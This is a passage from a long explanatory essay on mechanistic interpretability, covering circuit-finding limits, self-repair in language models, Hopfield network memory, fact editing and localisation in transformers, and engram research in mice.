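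Ahmed ran most of these tests once, on a single language model, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. A language model that could run code might do better. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes language models trained to read weights, with ordinary code handling the steps that involve no weights. Ahmed reports that these models simulated small transformers with up to 99 percent accuracy. However, a computer can already find a network's output by running it, and calculating that output from the weights doesn't show what the network's activity represents.

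*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks involving networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion parameters. The best models could read small networks and write working control networks without running them. They could not yet repair language models by editing their weights, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

Writing a network is also a different skill from understanding a trained one. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 networks for language tasks, released by Singh and colleagues, whose weights were written directly instead of learned in training. In these networks, 99 percent of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. They are essentially ordinary programs written as weights. Consistent with this, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*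 (2026) found that language models asked for a way to play miniature Atari games succeeded earlier with Python programs than with network weights. A model that writes such a network starts with the method and chooses weights to carry it out. Interpreting a trained network means working in the opposite direction, inferring an unknown method from weights that were set by training.

### The distance to frontier models

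These methods are far from working on frontier models, the most capable ones available. The largest language model anyone has fully decomposed with the adversarial method has 67 million parameters, and one with 500 billion would be about 7,500 times larger. Qwen-3-8B is much larger than the 67-million-parameter model, but the work on it covered only one of its matrices. Vigouroux and Sharkey call even their 12-layer model "tiny by frontier-model standards".

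Sparse training has similar limits. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to learn from them what kinds of circuit to look for in stronger models.

More computation would help with the decomposition, but someone must still interpret the parts. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They hope to automate this work, as do Bushnaq and colleagues. Automation would help most if complex abilities consist of many simple circuits. Gao and colleagues also consider that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case faster searching would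 not produce a short account.

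## How to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct

To judge whether a network has a short and true explanation, researchers need a way to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right. They can check an explanation of a computer chip, because engineers designed the chip and know what every part is for, but they have no comparable reference for brains or language models.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

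In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had already traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors from photographs of the chip. A simulation built from this wiring could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which Jonas and Kording treated as the chip's behaviours. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike. They had the chip's complete wiring and activity, and could disable any transistor.

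They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

An algorithm that sorts neurons by their connections divided the transistors in one region of a chip into several types. Some types matched real functions, such as holding data from one step to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the algorithm's types did not show how the chip carries out an instruction.

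Next, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. None of these 186 is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Each helps to form something like an adder, which only one of the games needs as it starts.

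Some transistors also switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons respond to features of an image. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they presented as examples had no direct role in setting brightness. The correlation probably arose because the games drew brighter pixels at some stages than at others and used different parts of the chip at each stage. The other analyses had similar problems.

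| Analysis | Finding | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between transistors | Most pairs were nearly independent, but larger groups were not | Brain recordings show the same pattern, and it does not identify any function |
| Average activity of each region | Regions had their own rhythms, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | The decoder influences the status bits, which is true | It missed a real influence on the registers and found a false link within the decoder |
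| Summarising all the activity with six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

None of these methods involved looking for the hierarchy of parts within parts that engineers use to understand the chip. The games also used many functions at once, so disabling a transistor could not isolate any single function. Jonas and Kording suggest that it would have helped to control exactly which instructions the chip ran, and to have a theory that led researchers to look for adders.

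Results from the chip may not apply to brains, which are noisy, slow, massively parallel and the product of evolution. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Brain areas also seem more specialised than the parts of a chip, which uses the same adder for every game, so a neuron's responses may be a better guide to its function than a transistor's. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising from the chip, but they point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study, since it has one kind of part, no randomness and far fewer parts than most brains. The methods may well work better on brains. But on the chip, the methods produced familiar-looking results even when they had failed, so such results are not evidence that they have succeeded.

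### Simulating a network without explaining it

The simulated chip was an exact copy, and it predicted the state of every transistor. The study depended on it, but it didn't explain how the chip works. Similarly, a copy of an artificial network's weight file predicts everything the original will do but explains none of it, because the copy is just as hard to understand as the original. Accurate prediction therefore can't be the only test of an explanation.

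A simulation can still help researchers find an explanation. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. This task requires matching the points in the two images that show the same thing. By tracing the network's weights, they found that it relied mainly on negative weights that suppressed false matches, rather than positive weights that detected true ones. This finding predicts far less than the network does, but it explains how the network solves the problem and suggests what to look for in a brain.

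### When a part matters but does something else

The usual test of an explanation is to change a part of the network and see whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the part is causally relevant. It is harder to establish the part's causal role, which is the operation it performs.

Adult zebra finches sing a learned song that hardly varies. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and it receives excitatory signals from another area, Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif in five birds with a drug. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of young birds. When the team permanently destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds' songs were close to normal when they began singing again two days later. The drug experiment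 alone would have suggested that Nif stores or produces part of the song.

To find out why, the team recorded from HVC before and after destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity fell sharply, and its pattern during singing changed. Both recovered over the next few days, along with the song. The timing of the activity recovered mostly overnight, when the birds were not practising. So HVC can produce the song without Nif, but it needs time to adjust to the loss of input. Nif contributes causally to singing but does not store the song. The team found a similar mismatch in rats, where temporarily silencing the motor cortex ruined a learned sequence of lever presses that survives permanent damage to the same area.

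Permanent damage can be misleading too. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Losing either one causes only temporary difficulty, while losing both causes lasting difficulty. A researcher who destroyed only one might wrongly conclude that it plays no part. A recovered behaviour also doesn't mean that the old mechanism has returned. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, but some of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

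Language models can compensate for damage immediately. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the model's score for the correct next token. They defined

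self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

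Much of this repair comes from sources other than backups. Perhaps 30 percent comes from a step that rescales the model's activity to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually reduces the total activity, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a model after the removal of three heads that copy a name into the answer. Two heads that normally suppress the copied name accounted for 39 percent of the repair, because there was less for them to suppress. A head can therefore have a large effect in the intact model even if removing it barely changes the output.

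The result also depends on what researchers put in place of the part they remove. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on a steady signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that the signal carried anything about a particular city. The zeroing test alone would have looked like evidence that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals.

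### From causal roles to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience to propose five principles for inferring a mechanism, together with a general warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it. The principles are:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
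3. Distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Work out how the parts' roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same in other conditions or networks, and reconsider the choice of unit if necessary.

For the third principle, they recommend stating what operation a part performs and predicting what should and shouldn't change when someone interferes with it. Yavuz's replacement test fits this advice. If the neurons had held the answer to each question, replacing their values with those from another question should have disturbed that answer.

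A study of mice illustrates the fourth. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of a motor area predicts that movement. Each side might hold the plan alone, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its predictive activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. So either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that the activity can recover, but not what the recovery depends on.

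These principles help eliminate bad explanations, but they don't set a threshold for accepting an explanation as correct. A researcher could follow all of them and still be left with two explanations that fit equally well.

### Several explanations of the same network

A small network could compute the exclusive-or of A and B in two ways at once. Suppose one pair of hidden neurons detects "A or B" and "A and B", and the output neuron subtracts the second signal from the first. Another pair detects "A without B" and "B without A", and the output neuron adds both signals to the same total. If the output neuron activates whenever the total is above 0.5, it gives the right answer with both pairs in place or with either pair removed. Each pair is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but the two share no hidden neurons and use different steps.

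A single neuron can also have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron is active only when both its inputs are active. If being active means "yes", the neuron computes "and". If being silent means "yes", the same neuron outputs "yes" whenever at least one input is "yes", so it computes "or".

Méloux and colleagues found both kinds of ambiguity in their exhaustive search of small networks. Their result depends on the criteria that interpretability researchers currently use, and stricter criteria might rule out some of the alternatives. It also comes from toy tasks, but there is a general reason to expect the problem in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a task can have several circuits that overlap little and reproduce the network's behaviour almost equally well. This is because a network has far more subsets of connections than it has distinguishable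 outputs. For example, if 50 connections each add something to a total, they have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Small differences in the total don't matter as long as the network's answer stays the same. If only a million totals can be told apart, an average of about a billion subsets share each one.

Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the character it had to identify first. Yavuz tested whether different sets of neurons could each have this kind of effect in smaller models, with one to two billion parameters. For each of several similar two-step questions, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step, and tested all 4,096 subsets. Across three models, the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those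 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less confident" after seeing some of the results.

Some of the variety comes from the search method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined 75 circuits for a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" must follow a later "A B C" with "D". Circuits found with common tokens had different connections from those found with rare tokens, but circuits from each group generally worked on the other group's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also produced different circuits. The search removes connections one by one, and when either of two connections is enough for the task,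 a tiny difference can determine which one it removes. As a check, the researchers trained other models to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

Alternative circuits don't always describe the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. To tell whether two circuits are really different, researchers therefore have to test each one under the conditions used to find the other.

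Two circuits contradict each other only if each is claimed to be the whole mechanism. The full explanation of the exclusive-or network is that it does the same calculation twice, by different methods. Such an explanation may be unique, but it will be longer than either circuit alone.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues examined how hard it is to find circuits in networks made of layers of ordinary artificial neurons. They call a circuit sufficient if it produces the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, but a useless one, so the question is whether one exists with at most u neurons.

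For a single input, finding such a circuit is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit is a quick way to check it. But if P ≠ NP, as computer scientists generally assume, any method that can find such a circuit in every network needs an amount of work that grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Finding a circuit that is right for every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed one may take too long. A network that takes 100 binary values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. This may explain why some circuits pass tests on a chosen set of examples and then fail on others.

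Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks, and so is finding one close to the smallest, under every kind of approximation studied. The same theory shows that it is easy to label neurons by finding those that respond to one set of examples and not to another.

These worst-case results show that no efficient method works on every network, but trained networks are a tiny fraction of all possible networks and may have structure that makes the search easier. Many other NP-complete problems are manageable in practice. Scheduling programs, for example, routinely find good timetables. Adolfi and colleagues show that the single-input problem can be translated into a well-studied logic problem, for which good software already exists. They accept that trained networks might be easier, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often give inconsistent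 or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is fairly weak, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

Researchers can also look for a sufficient circuit that need not be the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is easy to find a sufficient circuit for one input, along with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. For 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 runs, whereas trying every subset would take about 10³⁰¹. The resulting circuit is sufficient, but it may still contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons.

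### The dispute over whether short explanations exist

Even an unlimited search would fail if no short explanation existed. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that there probably isn't one. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might take up a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same. The essay adds that a short explanation would leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracing every molecule.

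This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against a short explanation of how the model does it. A spelling checker needs a long list of words, but "it looks each word up in a list" is a short and true account of its method. Facts may likewise account for much of a language model's size, while the method for using them is simpler. Nobody yet knows how far the facts and the method can be separated. The essay also described the practical returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", but later work has made that description out of date. For example, researchers used small circuits in sparse models to predict an unexpected error.

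*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind those sparse models, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. It proposes demanding tests of explanations. One is to replace a feature's real activity with the activity its description predicts, and see whether the model still performs as well. Another is to replace everything an explanation treats as irrelevant. The essay acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, but argues that such tests provide a way to measure progress. As an example of progress, it compares a 2022 circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, with recent circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is imperfect because the recent circuits come from models trained to be simple.

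One reader replied that a model absorbs so much detail about the world that no person could hold a full explanation in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't completely solve this, because something elsewhere in the model might make the answer wrong. Self-repair makes this a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. A defender could settle for answers that are reliable but not certain, but the reader doubted that this would still count as the ambitious goal. The essay concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

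Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for simplicity in the short program that builds and trains a network, rather than in the trained network. They conjecture that the brain's rules for development and learning may also be much easier to understand than the connections and responses they produce. Such rules would apply to many networks and could explain why networks of a certain kind tend to succeed.

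But they don't explain how a particular network works. The simulations of fly motion vision, for example, shared the same wiring and training but reached different solutions.

The fourth premise requires only that short explanations are hard to find, not that they are impossible. This is true of today's large networks. Researchers can explain some of their behaviours but have no short account of a whole network that passes strict tests. The premise could become false if better methods let researchers find such accounts routinely, and neither the complexity results nor the existence of alternative circuits rules this out.

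## How patterns can be stored in and recalled from connections

A Hopfield network, unlike a large trained network, has a short and complete explanation because a simple formula sets its weights. Researchers can therefore work out exactly how much its connections reveal about its memories. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) presented the network as a model of how a brain might recall a whole memory from part of it.

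### Storage and recall

Each of the network's N units has a value of 1 (active) or −1 (inactive), and a pattern is a list of N such values. Hopfield mostly wrote the values as 1 and 0, but 1 and −1 make the arithmetic simpler. To store the patterns a, b, c and so on, the weight between units i and j is

wᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + cᵢcⱼ + …

Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if they differ. The table of these additions and subtractions for one pattern is called its outer product, so the network's weights are a sum of outer products. The diagonal is set to zero, so no unit connects to itself. The formula resembles Hebb's rule because units that are active together excite each other, but it also strengthens the connection between units that are inactive together.

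To recall a pattern, we set the units to a cue, such as a damaged copy of the pattern. The units then update one at a time in random order. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. If the total is zero, the unit keeps its old value.

The network always settles. To see why, define its energy as

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where the sum covers every i and j, and s lists the current values. Because the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i, every change of value lowers E. There are only finitely many states, so the changes must stop. The network is then in a stable state, and recall has succeeded if that state is the pattern the cue came from.

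Hopfield simulated 30 units that stored five random patterns. The network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 percent of the time when up to five of the cue's values were wrong, but only about 20 percent of the time when 12 were wrong.

### Two memories in four units

Suppose that four units store a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Units | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Weight |
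|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Only two connections remain, and both are inhibitory. A state is stable if units 1 and 4 have opposite values and units 2 and 3 do too. The four states that meet this condition are a, b and their negatives, (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1).

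If we know the first two values are both 1, we can hold those units fixed and let the others update. Unit 3 receives −2 from unit 2 and becomes −1, and unit 4 receives −2 from unit 1 and becomes −1, which completes a. Starting with 1 and −1 gives b in the same way. Knowing only the values of units 1 and 4 would not help, because they are the same in both patterns.

If both weights are changed from −2 to 2, units 1 and 4 must agree, as must units 2 and 3, so the network stores (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), along with their negatives. A map that gave the connections and their strengths but not their signs would be identical for the two networks, although they have no memory in common. This is a serious problem for reading memories from a connectome, which does not directly record signs.

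Recall requires an update rule as well as weights. Suppose all four units update simultaneously instead of one at a time. If units 1 and 4 both start at 1, each turns the other to −1 and then back to 1, and the network never settles.

With the signed weights and the update rule, a researcher can find every stable state of this network. But the researcher can't tell from the weights whether someone stored a or its negative, because both have the same outer product, or what unit 1 stands for. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) might represent a smell, a place or a word. To find out, the researcher would have to trace the unit's inputs back to their source or record its responses.

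### How many patterns fit

Storing more patterns makes recall less reliable. When the network is in pattern a, the total input to unit i is

(N − 1)aᵢ + cross-talk

The first term comes from pattern a itself and favours the correct value. The cross-talk comes from all the other patterns. For unit 1 in the example, the first term is 3 and the cross-talk is −1, so the total is 2 and the unit keeps its value. With p random patterns, the cross-talk is a sum of (N − 1)(p − 1) terms that are each 1 or −1, and its typical size is about √(Np). For 10 patterns in 100 units, the cross-talk is typically about 30, while the first term is 99. Adding patterns makes the cross-talk more likely to outweigh the first term and give a unit the wrong value. The textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* notes that one such error makes later errors more likely.

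In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate how many patterns a very large network can store. Recall works up to about 0.138 patterns per unit and then fails abruptly. Just below this limit, about 1.5 percent of the recalled values are wrong. A network of 1,000 units could therefore store about 138 patterns, with about 15 errors in each. If recall must be free of errors, a network of N units can store only about N/(2 ln N) patterns, or about 72 for 1,000 units.

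These limits apply to random patterns. The four-unit network stores 0.5 patterns per unit because a and b agree in exactly half of their values, which keeps the cross-talk small. Similar patterns are harder to store. When two patterns in one of Hopfield's 100-unit simulations differed in only 10 values, they often merged into a single stable state.

### False memories and shared weights

A Hopfield network also has stable states other than the patterns stored in it. These include the negatives of the stored patterns and mixtures, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three stored patterns. Amit and colleagues also found stable states unrelated to any stored pattern. When Hopfield started his 30-unit network from random states, about 10 percent of the trials ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. A researcher who simulated a network perfectly and listed its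 stable states would therefore find some that are not stored memories.

Each weight is also shared by all the stored memories. If a network stores 10 patterns, each weight is a sum of 10 contributions, and 252 different combinations of them would give a weight of zero. Even a missing connection can be part of a memory. In the four-unit example, units 1 and 2 have no connection because the contributions of a and b cancel. To erase a without affecting b, we would have to subtract a's outer product from the whole table, which would create connections that were not there before.

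Each memory is spread over all the weights, so losing some connections makes recall gradually worse instead of deleting particular memories. Recall also depends little on the exact strengths of the weights. When Hopfield replaced every weight with 1 or −1, according to its sign, 100 units could store nine patterns about as accurately as they had stored 12 with the full weights. In this model, a map that records only the sign of each connection therefore preserves most of the memories. Without the signs, the memories can be impossible to determine from the strengths, even in a network of four units.

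### Language models as stores of facts

Language models learn facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. Much research has looked for these facts in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers and process each token separately. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how this idea led to methods for editing facts.

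In a simple version, each neuron in the layer has a key k, made of its incoming weights, and a value v, made of its outgoing weights. If h is the activity that enters the layer, the output is

f(k₁·h)v₁ + f(k₂·h)v₂ + f(k₃·h)v₃ + …

Activity that represents the Space Needle might match one key closely, and the corresponding value would make "Seattle" more likely. Without the function f, the layer would be a single matrix, v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, which is again a sum of outer products. Each product links a key to a different pattern, rather than linking a pattern to itself as in a Hopfield network. If two keys overlap, a query for one fact also retrieves part of the other, so these memories have cross-talk too.

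Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that feed-forward layers can be rewritten exactly in this form, with a more complicated measure of similarity in place of the dot product. This is weaker evidence about real models than it sounds, because the proof needs only sufficiently varied examples of a layer's inputs and outputs, so it would apply equally to a layer with random weights that had learned nothing. But Garcia and colleagues also used the idea to build layers that store chosen facts, which transformers could retrieve. Retrieval required the right answer to score clearly higher than the alternatives, because attention passes on a slightly noisy version of the key.

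### Editing a fact without knowing where it is

ROME, an editing method introduced in 2022, adds a single outer product to a matrix in one feed-forward layer, so that the key for the Space Needle retrieves, say, Rome instead of Seattle. The layer to edit was chosen by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activity in a few layers to see how much the right answer's probability recovers. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", but only 0.001 after noise was added to the name. If restoring certain layers brings the answer back, those layers seem to carry the fact.

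Hase and colleagues tested whether this is also where editing works best. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. On average, ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 percent at every other layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to only 94.8 percent. Tracing was hardly more useful for predicting where to erase or strengthen a fact.

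One proposed explanation is that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. An edit can therefore change a model's answer without changing the weights that produced the old one.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness, a general tendency rather than a single fact. Earlier researchers had found 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads where a simple edit made its answers more truthful. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads had much less effect, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located in the original 16. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that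 head alone made the model about as truthful as retraining it did. A successful edit shows that a location can control a behaviour, but many other locations may also be able to control it.

Locating facts more finely may still help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that chooses individual neurons for each fact, and reports that it changed the intended facts more reliably than methods based on causal tracing and disturbed similar, unrelated facts less. Cross-talk causes some of these disturbances. Adding an outer product vkᵀ changes the response to another key k′ by (k·k′)v, so facts with overlapping keys change together. The problem grows with the number of edits. When Garcia and colleagues changed 10 percent of the facts in a test set, existing methods scored as low as about 30 percent on a combined measure of making the right changes and avoiding others. Replacing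 the whole feed-forward layer with a newly built one scored nearly 100 percent, though only in a proof of concept.

### Several layers and several routes

Recent work suggests that recalling even one fact takes several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a small set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". In every other layer up to the last one in the set, they replaced the name's activity with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the layers where the activity was replaced to process Merkel's name.

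In tests of 2,000 facts in each of two models, the name had to pass through an average of about five of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven of the 36 in Qwen3 8B. The necessary layers were often not adjacent. For about 80 percent of the facts in each model, the search also found a different set of layers that could produce the answer, usually a longer one that ended deeper in the network.

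This could explain why tracing and editing disagree. An edit may work because it changes a step the name has to pass through, even if the fact comes from weights elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues go further and conclude that the models store each fact across several layers. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a necessary layer might only convert the name into a form that another layer can use. They also don't know whether the models normally use the alternative routes. If the models do, facts may be harder to erase than the memorised lines of Python that Vigouroux and Sharkey removed with few side effects.

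Feed-forward layers still seem to matter most. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), removing them harmed the prediction of factual words, relative to words like "the", more than removing attention did, though removing attention also had a substantial effect. But not every feed-forward layer retrieves facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examined a model's last feed-forward layer on 160 factual prompts and found that it mainly amplified answers that earlier layers had already made likely. The paper explains that middle feed-forward layers promote the right answer, while the last one mostly corrects or adjusts the prediction.

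### How many bits each parameter holds

Researchers can measure how much a model has memorised without knowing where the information is stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no general rules to learn. They measured how many fewer bits it takes to encode the sequences with the model than without it. As the training set grew, this saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store memorised data.

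The number of bits a network stores per parameter depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Hopfield's 100-unit network with weights of 1 and −1 stored at most about 1,250 bits in 4,950 connections, or about a quarter of a bit per connection.

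Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to memorise made-up facts, each linking a subject and a relation to a random object. For sets of at least 1,560 facts, the smallest models that memorised every fact stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. The largest set had 49,920 facts covering 16,640 entities. Specifying one of these entities takes about 14 bits, so the set contained about 700,000 bits.

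The attention and feed-forward weights could not have held all of this. The smallest successful model had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which lists a vector of 19 numbers for every entity and relation. Even if each of those parameters held a full 32 bits, together they would hold less than 150,000 bits. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embedding table, which had about 316,000 parameters. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which made the table much shorter. The model then needed vectors of about 45 numbers instead of 6.

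Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary and build most names from several tokens, so their embedding tables probably hold a much smaller share of the facts they store. But the experiment shows that where a transformer stores facts depends on its design as well as on the facts. It is easier to estimate how much a model stores in total. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter from earlier work, and uses the link between size and factual knowledge to estimate how many parameters a model has when its developer has not disclosed the number.

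## Where brains keep long-term memories and whether a brain map could reveal one

In ordinary use, a language model can store a memorised fact only in its parameters, but a brain might store one in its synapses, in how readily its neurons fire, or in molecules inside those neurons. Neuroscientists call the lasting physical change that holds a particular memory an engram, whatever form that change takes.

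Long-term memories probably don't depend on continuous brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient's brain until its electrical activity stops, and the patient's memories survive. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite such cases as evidence that long-term memories depend on stable structures. A map of a dead brain could therefore contain a memory if it recorded the right structures. If the engram, the physical trace of a memory, consists of which neurons connect to which, a connectome (a map of those connections) would include it. If the engram consists of synaptic strengths, a connectome would show it only roughly, and if it consists of molecules inside neurons, a connectome would miss it.

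### Tagging the cells that were active during learning

Researchers can find some of the neurons involved in a memory because a neuron switches on a gene called Fos after a burst of activity. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used this gene to make the neurons respond to light. They worked on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2 to 4 percent of the cells are active in any one place. The method has five steps:

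1. The researchers breed mice in which any neuron that switches on Fos also makes a protein called tTA.
2. They inject a virus that carries the gene for channelrhodopsin, a channel that makes a neuron fire when blue light hits it. A neuron makes the channel only if tTA binds to a switch next to the gene.
3. They put the drug doxycycline in the mice's food. It prevents tTA from binding, so the neurons remain untagged.
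4. They withhold the drug for two days, then place each mouse in a box where it hears a tone and receives shocks to its feet. Neurons that are active during this period start to make the channel. The drug then goes back into the food.
5. Later, they put the mouse in a different box and shine light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre.

Mice freeze when frightened. Before training, the mice hardly froze in the second box, with or without the light. After training, they froze about 15 percent of the time when the light was on. This rose to about 25 percent when the researchers withheld the drug for only one day, which tagged fewer unrelated cells, and to about 35 percent when they tagged and lit cells on both sides of the brain. By comparison, mice that return to a box where they received shocks typically freeze about 60 percent of the time.

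The light had no such effect on mice that had visited the same box without shocks, although a similar number of their cells carried the channel. In another control, the researchers tagged the cells that were active in a harmless open space, then shocked the mice in a different place. These mice had a fear memory, but shining light on the tagged cells did not make them freeze. The two places had activated groups of cells that overlapped no more than expected by chance.

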